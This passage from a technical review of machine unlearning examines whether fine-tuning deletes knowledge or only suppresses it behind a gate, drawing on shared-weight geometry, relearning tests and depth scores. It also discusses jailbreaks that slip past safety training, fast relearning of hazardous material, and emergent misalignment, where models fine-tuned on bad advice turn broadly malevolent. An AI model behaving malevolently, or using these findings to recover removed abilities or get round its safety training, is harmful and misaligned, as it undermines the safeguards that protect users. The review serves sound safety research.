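Training can do more than edit activations linearly, but the same geometry applies whenever one set of weights responds to both features. Suppose the forget loss pushes the response to B from 1 to 0 while the retain loss holds the response to A at its original value. The smallest weight change that achieves both has norm 1/√(1 − ρ²), the same factor as before.

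The number of training steps grows even faster. When the cosine ρ is close to 1, gradient descent first changes the weights along the direction the features share, which halves the response to B and lowers the response to A by almost as much. It then has to separate the two responses using the small difference between the features, at a rate proportional to 1 − ρ.

| Cosine between A and B | Smallest norm of the change | Steps until the response to B is at 5 percent |
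|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 2,300 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 23,000 |
| 1 | impossible | never |

The numbers in the last column are invented to illustrate plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, with A and B equally common in training. If the cosine is 0.99 and a developer stops after 1,000 steps, the network will still respond to B at nearly half strength and will have lost part of its response to A.

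In the networks where Samanta and colleagues had put A and B on the same line, no linear edit could separate them, but suppressing B at a nonlinear output did not harm A. The fuller results also show the effects on detecting B and on the 15 features, including A, that the network was supposed to keep.

| Change | Detection of B (0.5 is guessing) | Error on A | Average error on all 15 kept features |
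|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.020 | 0.0228 |
| Remove B's direction | 0.499 | 0.046 | 0.0276 |
| Remove all linear information about B | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.0270 |
| Divide B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.020 | 0.0228 |
| Train only the output stage to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.020 | 0.0228 |

The number 17 comes from the loss on B's output, which was (*y* − *t*)²/16 + *y*² for a correct value *t* and an output *y*. This loss is lowest at *y* = *t*/17. As long as the internal representation stays fixed, a network that already outputs B as accurately as it can need only scale that output down to minimise the loss. Removing the information about B would not lower the loss further. In practice, training with Adam usually pushed the output all the way to zero.

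Samanta and colleagues imposed this overlap, but it can also arise on its own. When they let small networks form their own representations, A and B ended up in nearly opposite directions in 5 percent of runs if the two features occurred independently, and in 48 percent if they never occurred together.

### How much do real models share?

In language models, the clearest sign that facts share weights is spillover, where unlearning one fact also weakens others. In the work on MUDMAN, unlearning "Paris" as the capital of France also unlearned "Rome" as the capital of Italy, about 75 percent as strongly. Plain gradient descent would give that ratio if three-quarters of the equally active weights behind the first answer also served the second. Spillover was mostly stronger for countries closer to France, and it affected only correct answers.

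If the retain set includes questions about Italy, their gradient pushes the shared weights back up, and the rest of the change has to fall on weights specific to France. This makes deletion slower but steers it towards the right weights. Questions that the developers leave out of the retain set have no such effect, so the changes to shared weights damage the model's answers to them.

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) measured where ordinary unlearning makes its changes. They ranked directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations on hazardous biology texts by how much the activations varied along them. The top 50 directions also accounted for 36 percent of the variation on harmless texts from the same field. These directions corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA" and even to common words such as "the", while lower-ranked directions responded to particular virus strains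 and laboratory methods.

Counting only the part of each update within the analysed directions, the ordinary methods put 33 to 41 percent into the top 50 directions. An attacker who retrained the model on similar texts put 34 percent there. This supports the argument for CIR, that unlearning targets knowledge that is too general, and it explains fast relearning without assuming a gate. The forget gradient may have left the specific facts nearly untouched because the concepts around them were easier to change.

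Unrelated abilities may share fewer neurons than researchers used to think. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *I Can See Everything*. But these neurons often have smaller, related functions too. Unlearning has trouble with related abilities, since a retain set for dangerous biology consists largely of harmless biology. A neuron with one function can also serve many abilities if they all depend on that function.

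The amount of knowledge that training must preserve also depends on how developers define the unwanted ability. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports that suppressing a single French feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from writing French but left intact its comprehension of French and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers made this change by hand and only raise the question of whether fine-tuning works the same way. But if a retain set includes French texts for the model to understand, it will keep most of the model's knowledge of French in place, so training can change only whether the model writes French.

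### Whether removal means rebuilding

A more general argument is that, because abilities share weights, thorough unlearning with little compute may be impossible. A network learns whatever structure helps prediction, and what people regard as one ability depends on many parts of that structure. Removing the ability means rearranging those parts while keeping everything else that depends on them, so the compute needed should be proportional to how much structure has to change. Reconnecting an input to an output through existing structure takes far less compute. On this argument, ordinary unlearning ends in suppression, and thorough removal requires either damaging the network and retraining it or training a new one from scratch.

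*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* provides some of the best evidence for this. Networks trained to copy an oracle's outputs relearned the unwanted ability quickly if they had started from the original weights, and slowly if they had started from random ones. Training a network to match the right outputs was evidently not enough to rebuild its underlying structure. But the experiment compared the two starting points under only one kind of training, so it doesn't show that every other kind would fail from the original weights.

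Deletion also requires less than the argument implies, at least for narrow facts. A network that had never learned the capital of France would still have the concept of a capital. By the relearning standard, training has to remove only the link between France and Paris and can leave that shared concept intact. Broad abilities are harder to delete. A network that had never seen any French might lack a lot of structure that the trained network also uses for Spanish or European history, and rebuilding that structure could take significant extra training.

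RepSelect gives a reason to doubt that robust removal must take a lot of computation. Like CIR, it weakens the most common directions in each update, which cuts the top 50 directions' share of the change to about 6 percent. Sondej and colleagues allowed every method the same small amount of disruption to ordinary text. After an attacker had retrained the models, the fall in the probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best older method. One run took 5 to 20 minutes, and MMLU accuracy stayed within 1 to 2 percent of the original. This shows that training can make unlearning much more robust than usual without rebuilding the network, though it doesn't prove deletion, because the researchers did not compare the results with a network that had never learned the material.

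If sharing is the main obstacle, networks that share less should be easier to unlearn from. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) reports this pattern in grokked networks, which began to generalise only after training long past the point where they fitted their examples. Its explanation is that these networks have more separate modules, so different examples produce less similar gradients. In its simplified model, each example activates each module independently with the same probability, and inactive modules receive no gradient. If that probability is one in ten, two examples share about a tenth of their active modules, so unlearning one has little effect on the other.

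The number of weights behind a fact therefore doesn't reliably predict how hard the fact is to delete. Cheng (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, found that examples that resist unlearning rely on longer and deeper pathways, closer to the output, while easier ones use shorter pathways in the early and middle layers. This shows that difficulty depends on how an answer passes through the network, though it doesn't measure weight sharing directly. The shared-gate account needs to specify that spreading knowledge over many weights makes deletion hard mainly when those weights also support behavior that the retain set protects.

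## Whether fine-tuning takes the smallest change available

Even where shared weights mean that deleting knowledge requires a large change, this matters only if gradient descent tends to avoid large changes. For a simple kind of network, gradient descent provably ends at the smallest change, measured by the norm, that fits the new data.

### Why gradient descent can end at the smallest change

Suppose a network's outputs change in exact proportion to the changes in its weights. Each training example then has a fixed list of sensitivities, one per weight, giving the change in that example's output when the weight increases by 1. With squared-error loss, the gradient from one example is proportional to its error multiplied by this list. Every training step therefore changes the weights by a weighted sum of the examples' lists, so the total change over training, Δ, is also a weighted sum of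 these lists.

Any other change that gives the same outputs on the training examples can be written as Δ + *v*. The extra part *v* has no effect on any training output, so it is at right angles to every list of sensitivities, and therefore to Δ. With bars for the norm, Pythagoras' theorem gives

|Δ + v|² = |Δ|² + |v|²

Every alternative is therefore longer than Δ. The additive network with 25 addresses fits this description because each score is a sum of weights multiplied by fixed inputs. So the norm of 3.71 that plain gradient descent reached there is the smallest that brings all 25 scores to zero.

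A small change can still have wide effects. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, starts from the smallest-norm result and examines what else changes when a network learns a few new examples. It proves a lower bound on the change in other outputs, which depends on how strongly the weight directions used for the new examples also affect those outputs. In experiments with small networks, penalizing movement kept the weights closer to their starting values, but other outputs still changed a lot when this overlap was large. The proof covers squared error and few training examples, and the bound weakens as the number of examples grows. So a preference for small changes doesn't by itself keep a gate from affecting permitted answers.

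### What breaks the argument

Real networks multiply weights together, so their outputs don't change in proportion to the weights, but they can come close to doing so while the weights stay near their starting values. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). Fine-tuning often followed the near-linear description when they phrased a task as filling in a missing word, which resembles the model's original training. They also extended the theory to the Adam optimizer.

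Closeness is not guaranteed, however. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty of varying strength that pulls the weights back towards their starting values. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank update to them. The table shows their results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The third column gives the distance between the model's outputs and those of its linear approximation.

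| Strength of the pull | Norm of the change | Departure from the linear approximation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| None | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

Without the pull, training moved the weights 3.6 times as far as it did with a pull of strength 0.5, and accuracy was no better. This is fairly direct evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make the smallest change that works. It isn't conclusive, because two models with the same accuracy can fit their training examples to different degrees, and a closer fit may require more movement. The excess was much smaller on a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the distance was 0.69 with the pull and 0.96 without it.

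The argument can fail when parameters are multiplied together, as they are with the multiplicative gate. With a gate of 1 and 100 copies of 0.1, closing the gate alone would be a change of norm 1. Gradient flow shrinks the gate and the copies together towards zero, a change of norm √2, which is 41 percent larger than necessary. This happens because the sensitivities change along the way. If they had stayed at their starting values, halving both the gate and the copies would have removed the whole output, but in the actual network that leaves a quarter of it. With 100 copies of 1 behind the same gate, the norm of the change is within 1 percent of the minimum.

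The meaning of "smallest" also depends on the optimiser, and the proof is about plain gradient descent. Full-batch sign descent moved all 101 weights of the address network by 0.8, for a norm of about 8. This kept the largest change to any single weight as small as possible, because each score depends on five weights that together have to lower it by 4, so at least one of them must move by 0.8 or more. Plain gradient descent, by contrast, moved the gate by 3.45. Adam's version of "smallest" in a real network lies somewhere between these two.

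The usual language-model loss keeps falling as the probability of the desired word approaches 1, so training never reaches an exact fit, and the final weights depend on when the developer stops. With this loss, the proof describes a tendency at best.

### The wrapper experiments

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) named the idea that fine-tuning makes a minimal change on top of existing abilities. They worked mostly with small transformers whose abilities they could specify. They built some with Tracr, which converts a program directly into a transformer's weights, and trained others to count and locate letters in strings generated by an artificial grammar.

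In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues first trained a network to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, sometimes on data in which every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*. On that data, the network could use a shortcut, which was to count *a* and add one. They call a small transformation of an existing ability, such as adding one, a *wrapper*.

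When the network had seen almost no counting of *b* in its original training, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a* and damaged its performance on the new task. A linear readout could usually still recover the old count from the network's activations, except when little earlier practice on *b* was combined with the higher of the two learning rates tested.

They also tested how quickly the networks relearned to count *a* well. Networks with more earlier practice on *b* took 100 to 1,000 steps. Those with almost none, which had the clearest wrappers, were the slowest to recover, at about 3,000 steps. That was only about a third fewer than the comparison network, which had first learned to count *b* and needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate to learn *a*.

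A test on more natural text used small models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. The comparison model had never seen a story with a twist. Under one of their fine-tuning recipes, the two started level:

| Relearning steps | Stories with a twist, fine-tuned model | Stories with a twist, comparison model |
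|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The early lead is good evidence of suppression. Other recipes left the twists in up to 69 percent of stories before relearning began, so their fast recovery is weaker evidence.

These results don't establish that the networks learned a wrapper because it was a small change. Jain and colleagues did not compare the norm of the change with the norm of the change needed to delete the old ability, and two of their choices favoured a small change. They included a shortcut in the data that made adding one to an existing count an unusually easy solution, and they used learning rates a tenth and a hundredth of those in the original training, which limits how far the weights can move in a given number of steps. In a Tracr network, the higher rate did alter the attention pattern behind the old count, but only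 when the data contained no shortcut.

### A safety update that acts mainly on unsafe requests

A gate has to respond to particular inputs, unlike a wrapper that transforms every output. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) looked for this selectivity in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They trained small transformers to follow artificial prompts that combined an operation with an object, analogous to "design" and "bomb". Neither part was unsafe alone, just as designing a bicycle and explaining the history of bombs are both acceptable. They then fine-tuned the models to give one fixed empty reply to unsafe combinations and to answer safe ones as before.

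Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gave the change due to safety training. In the late feed-forward layers, this change acted mainly along a few directions, which unsafe prompts activated strongly. It had almost no effect on safe prompts. Its output lay mostly along directions that the old weights barely used, which separated the activations for unsafe prompts from the rest. Jailbreak prompts that succeeded in getting around the safety training hardly activated the change, as one would expect if they had failed to trigger a gate.

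The researchers then scaled the weight change up and down. Scaling it up made their weakest safety method more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe prompts. This is some of the best evidence for a conditional gate because it concerns the weight change itself, whereas most work on refusal covers only activations in finished models.

The rule for a single training step can explain why the change was confined to a few directions. Each example changes a weight matrix along one input direction, set by the example's activations, and one output direction, set by its error signals. If all unsafe prompts share a feature and require the same reply, their changes are similar, and the sum still has close to one input direction and one output direction. Safe prompts contribute little because the network already answers them correctly. Gradient descent would therefore produce a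 low-rank, fairly selective change here even if it were not biased toward either a gate or deletion.

That explanation depends on the reply being fixed, but real refusals vary more. Jain and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on Llama models, where activations for safe and unsafe requests also formed separate clusters. But they compared pretrained models with their chat versions, which differ by a lot of training unrelated to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues found no weight directions reserved for safety in such pairs, though their search could have missed a small update.

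### How few trained numbers are enough

Small updates can have large effects on mathematical reasoning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 percent by adjusting only 13 numbers. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem several times and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer.

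Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, reached only 83 percent with 13 trained numbers. With 120, it reached 84 percent, while reinforcement learning reached 95. Overall, supervised training needed 100 to 1,000 times as many trained numbers to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution makes the model learn every detail of its wording, relevant or not. A reward indicates only whether an attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit of information per attempt.

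They also suggest that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and that training mostly changed its style, such as by making its answers longer. Some of their other results support this. In a different training and evaluation setup, the same model scored 88.2 percent on GSM8K before any fine-tuning, so part of the 15-point gain may come from how the model presented its answers. Training 13 numbers in that setup raised the average across six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, and training all the weights raised it to 55.2 percent. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training.

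Supervised training can also work through a low-rank update, though a much bigger one. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek R1, allowing each weight matrix to change along only one input direction and one output direction.

| Test | Before training | One direction per table | All weights trained | Share of the gain recovered |
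|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 23% | 50% | 60% | 73% |
| MATH500, mathematics problems | 83% | 91% | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 49% | 58% | 59% | 90% |

These results make it more plausible that a small control can release a large stored ability, the reverse of a gate that blocks one. But both experiments restricted training to small updates. They show that such an update exists and that training can find it under that restriction, but they don't show what training does when it can change everything.

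"Small" is also a misleading description of the change to the weights. In the method of Morris and colleagues, each trained number scales a fixed pattern of changes, and many weight tables share the same number, so a single number can alter millions of weights. Ward and colleagues trained 448 separate pairs of directions across the whole model. These pairs contain up to about ten million numbers, equal to nearly 0.03 percent of the model's weight count.

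A preference for small norms would make ordinary training spread its changes over as many weights as possible, for the same reason that it favoured dividing a gate among layers. This fits the many tiny shifts found after toxicity training. Ward and colleagues restricted their update because the relevant changes after full fine-tuning are too numerous and diffuse to interpret easily.

### When the broad change is cheaper than the narrow one

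The most direct comparison of two solutions to the same fine-tuning task comes from research on *emergent misalignment*. A chat model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, also starts giving malevolent answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why the model becomes broadly misaligned when it could have learned only to give bad medical advice.

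The comparison required a model that had learned only the narrow behaviour. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not produce one. What worked was adding a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities had moved from the original model's, on subjects outside the narrow area. Training can therefore reach the narrow solution, but it needed the penalty to do so.

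Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions on the harmful training data. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller norm. It was also more stable, since disturbing the learned weights raised its loss less. For a given norm, it changed the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text more, which suggests that it used a concept the model already relied on.

This supports the idea that fine-tuning tends towards small changes. But the general solution had both a smaller norm and a lower loss, so the lower loss alone could explain why gradient descent favoured it.

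For the gate account, the result is only partly good news. A gate is a conditional change, like the narrow solution, and here the cheaper option was to change behaviour everywhere. An invented extension of the address network shows why. Let the network have a bias that it subtracts from every score, whatever the question, alongside the gate that reads the private-address feature at strength *h*. Together they have to lower the forbidden scores by 4, with the copies held fixed:

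bias + h × gate = 4

If training is free to change the scores of permitted answers, the smallest-norm solution has a norm of 4/√(1 + *h*²), and the bias supplies 1/(1 + *h*²) of the required change. If training must leave those scores unchanged, the bias must stay at zero, and the gate has to make the whole change itself, with a norm of 4/*h*.

| Strength of the feature on forbidden questions | Norm with no protection for permitted answers | Share of the work done by the bias | Norm with permitted answers unchanged |
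|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 50% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 80% | 8 |
| 0.25 | 3.9 | 94% | 16 |

The weaker the feature, the more training relies on the unconditional shift and the larger the change a purely conditional gate requires. A conditional change also has too little effect on training examples that activate its feature only weakly, while a bias acts at full strength on every example. This may partly explain why the general solution reached a lower loss.

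An unconditional shift leaves the stored addresses intact just as a gate does, so the finding supports suppression over deletion but not a gate in particular. Whether a gate forms should depend on how strongly training penalises changes elsewhere, through the retain set or a term like the one on KL divergence. The safety experiments on artificial prompts included safe examples that required normal answers, which may be why their update was so selective.

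In a talk on the work, Soligo and colleagues acknowledged that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they had not tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise. They also acknowledged that a concept's influence on pretraining text is still poorly defined, and that they had proposed explanations based on pretraining without running any pretraining experiments.

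Later work suggests that the general solution has less effect on prompts that differ more from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful data and scored their answers to 822 varied prompts. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts further from that average got less malevolent answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). They calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so answers to individual prompts are probably harder to predict. In the advice datasets, prompts closer to the average were also more open-ended, which could explain part of the pattern, but closeness and open-endedness were not linked in the insecure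 code dataset.

A pure bias would affect near and distant prompts equally, so these models seem to have learned something between a bias and a gate. Li and colleagues also question the finding by Soligo and colleagues that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on one shared direction for misalignment. In an Olmo model, Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. If each format of training data leads to its own broad solution, there may be several solutions that require only small changes, and which one requires the smallest change depends on the data.

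Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the phenomenon is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and the risky advice did produce emergent misalignment. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse it, and the model was then resistant to becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once they matched the lengths, further risky training could misalign the model again. They also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that a sudden turn in the direction of the weight change marks the onset of misalignment.

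The study covers one model and mainly one dataset, and it doesn't compare the norm or stability of general and narrow solutions. But its results are a reason to repeat that comparison with answers of equal length, since a superficial difference in the training data could affect which solution requires the smaller change.

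## When training erases and when it only hides

Fast relearning is good evidence that knowledge survived, but an unlearned network may also relearn the forbidden answer faster just because it starts with a slightly higher probability of giving it than one that was never trained on it. A clean test needs two networks that make the same predictions and differ only in their weights.

### Two students with the same outputs

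Lee, Foote and colleagues built such pairs for *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on one billion tokens of English and one billion of Korean, and an oracle of the same design on one billion tokens of English alone. In a second version, with 300 million weights, the skills to be removed were multiplication and division, and the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

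Two students then trained to match each oracle's predictions, with KL divergence as the loss. One started from the weights of the model that had the ability, the other from random weights. The training text included Korean, so the student that started with Korean ability had to match the oracle's poor predictions on it. In both versions the divergence fell almost to zero.

The researchers then trained the students and the oracle on the forbidden material for 500 steps. Only the student that had started from trained weights relearned quickly. The other learned at roughly the oracle's pace, and this ordering held at every learning rate they tried.

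The difference must come from how the weights turn errors into changes, because both students started with almost the same predictions and therefore almost the same errors. The multiplicative gate from earlier shows how much this can matter. The network that had learned the fact has a closed gate and 100 copies of 0.995, while one that never learned it has a gate of 0.1 and 100 copies of 0. Both output exactly 0. When both are trained to output 100 at a learning rate of 0.00001, the network with intact copies reaches 90 in about 22 steps, because the gradient on its gate is the error multiplied by the sum of the copies, 99.5. The other network needs more than 500 steps, because its gate and copies all start small and the size of each limits how fast the other can grow.

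In the additive address network, a relearning test would not detect the suppression. The gradient on each weight there depends only on the error and on fixed inputs, so two such networks with equal outputs relearn at the same speed, even if one of them still stores every address. The student's head start in Korean therefore also indicates that what survived was internal features or gated weights that amplify the new gradient.

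Of the three accounts, this result best fits the one in which the learning signal stops early, since a student that matches the oracle has no error left to learn from. But either a gate or many small shifts could have produced the same final network. The training wasn't simply too short, since in the Korean version it covered a full pass through the pretraining text.

### What happens when the encoder can change

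Samanta and colleagues could observe the stored signal directly. Their network compresses sixteen inputs into four hidden units and then reconstructs all sixteen. The weights leading into the hidden units form the *encoder*. One input, B, is the feature to suppress.

With the encoder frozen, restoring one bias partly recovered detection of B. The repaired output caught 35.5 percent of the inputs that contained B, at a threshold that gave about 1 percent false alarms. A cruder repair, which turned B's negative scores positive, made the output larger but lowered the detection score to 0.159, where guessing gives 0.5, because the output now responded more to B's absence than to its presence. A larger output alone therefore doesn't show that an ability has come back.

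When the encoder could also learn, at the same rate as the output stage, the norm of B's encoder weights fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave 0.501, compared with 0.820 in the matching networks with a frozen encoder. Restoring the bias also failed in networks with a trainable layer added behind a frozen encoder, where it reached only 0.538.

These networks were training on both B's loss and the losses of the other fifteen outputs. To separate their effects, Samanta and colleagues took 30 networks that had already suppressed B while the encoder was frozen. They unfroze the encoder and trained for another 5,000 steps on only part of the loss. They then checked whether B was still readable from the hidden units, using a linear readout and a more flexible one built from decision trees.

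| Further training | Norm of B's encoder weights | Linear readout | Decision trees | Decision trees, noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| On the other outputs, B present as usual | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| On the other outputs, B always zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| On B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

In the second row, B's output had no loss, and its output weights and bias did not change. The norm of its encoder weights still fell by nearly 99 percent.

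The cause is interference. B shares four hidden units with fifteen other features, so whenever B is present it disturbs the units that the other outputs read. B is also statistically independent of those features, so the disturbance never helps to predict them. Suppose B enters a hidden unit with weight *v*, and a retained output reads that unit with weight *c*. When B differs from its average by ξ, the retained output is off by *c·v·ξ*. If σ² is the variance of B, the average squared error rises by

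c² · v² · σ²

The gradient on *v* is then 2*c*²σ²·*v*, so each step of gradient descent removes the same fraction of *v*. Samanta and colleagues prove a version of this for many hidden units and outputs, with the other weights held fixed. In that version, any part of B's signal that affects no retained output receives no gradient and does not change.

This is a counterexample to the claim that training never deletes knowledge. Gradient descent removed most of the stored signal for B, even though the bias had already hidden B and B had no loss term of its own. Some signal remained because decay by a constant fraction never reaches zero, and the decision trees could still detect B at 0.718. Adding noise a tenth the size of the typical hidden activation reduced their detection to chance.

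The result favours the learning-signal view over the shared-gate account. A closed gate was already in place, and what happened to the weights behind it depended on whether a gradient reached them. When B was always zero, no gradient did, and the norm stayed at 0.2000. The presence or absence of a gradient explains both outcomes without assuming a preference for small changes.

It is less clear how often this happens in a language model. B was present in a tenth of all inputs, alongside everything the network had to keep, whereas a private address is probably inactive on nearly all other text, so it is more like the row in which B was always zero. Samanta and colleagues also imposed the encoder instead of training it, so some of the decay may be ordinary learning that the freeze postponed. In a normally trained network, the loss on B's own output would already have balanced the interference,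 and the pressure would appear only once unlearning removed that loss.

### How deep unlearning reaches in language models

Lee, Kim and Jo measure the depth of unlearning by swapping activations between their three networks. They run the full model on a question and its correct answer, but at one layer they swap in the activations of the model that never saw the material. The log-probability of the answer falls, and the size of the fall shows how much of the answer the full model had encoded by that layer. They then repeat the swap with the unlearned model's activations:

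erasure at a layer = fall with the unlearned model ÷ fall with the model that never saw the material

The *Unlearning Depth Score* is this ratio, capped between 0 and 1 and averaged over the layers, with more weight on those that encode more of the answer. It is 0 if the knowledge is intact and 1 if the activations hold no more of it than those of a model that never had it. In one example, an unlearned model no longer gave an author's genre, historical fiction. At layer 13 the two falls were 0.299 and 1.299, which gives an erasure of 0.23, and the score over all layers was 0.209. Reading the same activations directly through the full model's output stage had suggested an erasure of 0.801. Unlearning had apparently moved the answer to where later layers could still use it but a fixed readout couldn't detect it.

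The main experiment covered 150 versions of a Llama model with about a billion weights, produced by eight unlearning methods at various settings. The forget set consisted of questions about invented authors. A cutoff score of 0.77 best separated models trained on these authors from those that were not.

| Method | What the unlearning step does | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | copies the model's own predictions with the true word marked down | 0.871 |
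| AltPO | prefers an invented alternative to the true answer | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | penalises the true answer, adjusted for length | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | prefers "I don't know" to the true answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | pushes activations towards a random direction | 0.667 |
| NPO | penalises the true answer relative to the original model | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | gradient ascent on the forget set, descent on the retain set | 0.515 |
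| IdkNLL | trains the model to write "I don't know" | 0.251 |

Each figure describes a single model, the one that best balanced forgetting, privacy and general ability for that method. Only two of the eight models pass the threshold. One of them, UNDIAL, did very badly on tests of whether a model's outputs reveal what it trained on, scoring 0.091 out of 1.

The method that only teaches a stock reply scores lowest, as the shared-gate account would predict. In one model trained this way, erasure was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, titles and other facts. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" works as a denial of a yes-or-no answer but is unrelated in meaning to somebody's name, so in that case training changes only the output.

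Results also depended on the settings used with each method. A higher learning rate raised NPO's score from 0.619 to about 0.82, which crosses the threshold. This fits the idea that gentle training stops at the smallest sufficient change. However, larger steps also do more general damage, and the score is capped at 1, so it can't show any damage beyond the target.

A low depth score is better evidence of suppression than a high one is of deletion, because the score depends on where in the network the suppression happens. A gate in the last layers leaves the earlier activations alone and gives a low score. A gate in an early layer could prevent the model from assembling the answer, which would give a score close to 1 even if every weight that stores the fact were untouched. The score also can't distinguish a single gate from many small shifts at the same depth.

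### Forgetting that brief training can't reverse

Xu and colleagues sort unlearned models by whether brief retraining restores the lost performance and whether performance on the retain set also fell. They applied 100 deletion requests, one after another, to Yi-6B, a six-billion-weight language model, then briefly retrained it on all the forgotten texts. The table shows the results for plain gradient ascent, which does nothing to protect the retain set. Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9 percent on the forget set and 65.5 percent on the retain set. Drift is the average distance activations had moved by the end of unlearning, measured along the original model's two main directions of variation.

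| Learning rate in unlearning | Forget / retain accuracy after unlearning | Drift | Forget / retain accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% / 14.4% | 9.6 | 80.8% / 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% / 6.2% | 11.5 | 80.0% / 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 133 | 2.1% / 1.8% |

At the two lower learning rates, the model seemed ruined but had kept most of its abilities. The strongest evidence is its recovery on the retain set, because the retraining used only forgotten texts. A few of those could hardly have taught the model everything else again, so most of its abilities must have still been there, with something blocking them all. The recovery on the forget set is weaker evidence. Accuracy there ended above its original level, so the retraining must have taught the model some of those texts afresh, and Xu and colleagues did not compare the retrained model with one that had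 never seen them.

A block this broad looks more like an unconditional shift than a selective gate. The shift could come from changes to a few weights near the output or from small changes throughout the network. Xu and colleagues favour the first explanation for mild unlearning, arguing that slight changes near the output can distort predictions while leaving the deeper representations intact.

The highest learning rate destroyed the model along with the knowledge. Developers want lasting loss on the forget set alone, and Xu and colleagues found just one candidate, which combined gradient ascent, a retain loss and a restriction to the most influential weights. Forget accuracy fell from 78.9 to 37.8 percent and recovered only to 46.9 after retraining, while retain accuracy fell from 65.5 to 55.9 and recovered to 58.3. The researchers call this "seemingly irreversible", and they are right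 to be cautious, because they retrained that model only on retained texts and, in a second run, only on unrelated ones. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

### Masks that lift together

Retraining a network on only some of the facts it lost can help show whether one shared gate blocks them all or each fact is blocked separately. If the gate is shared, lifting it should bring back all the facts behind it, including those left out of the retraining.

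Yang, Kim and colleagues ran this test in *Erase or Hide?* on Llama and Qwen models with three billion weights. The forget set consisted of three-choice questions about celebrities. They kept the questions that the unlearned model got wrong, retrained it on a tenth of the forget set and tested it on the rest. In the Llama model, accuracy on the facts left out of retraining rose from 0 to 68 percent when the unlearning method was gradient ascent, 53 percent when it was RMU and 48 percent when it was gradient ascent with a retain loss.

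Those gains support the idea of a shared block, but some others in this study do not. Guessing among three answers would give about 33 percent accuracy, and the models unlearned with DPO and NPO reached only 32 and 18 percent. Yang, Kim and colleagues also present retraining on harmless instructions as recovering forgotten facts, but with the older methods it beat guessing in only two of twelve cases, both in Qwen. The shared element could also be a tendency to avoid the right option in this question format, which retraining on a few questions would remove.

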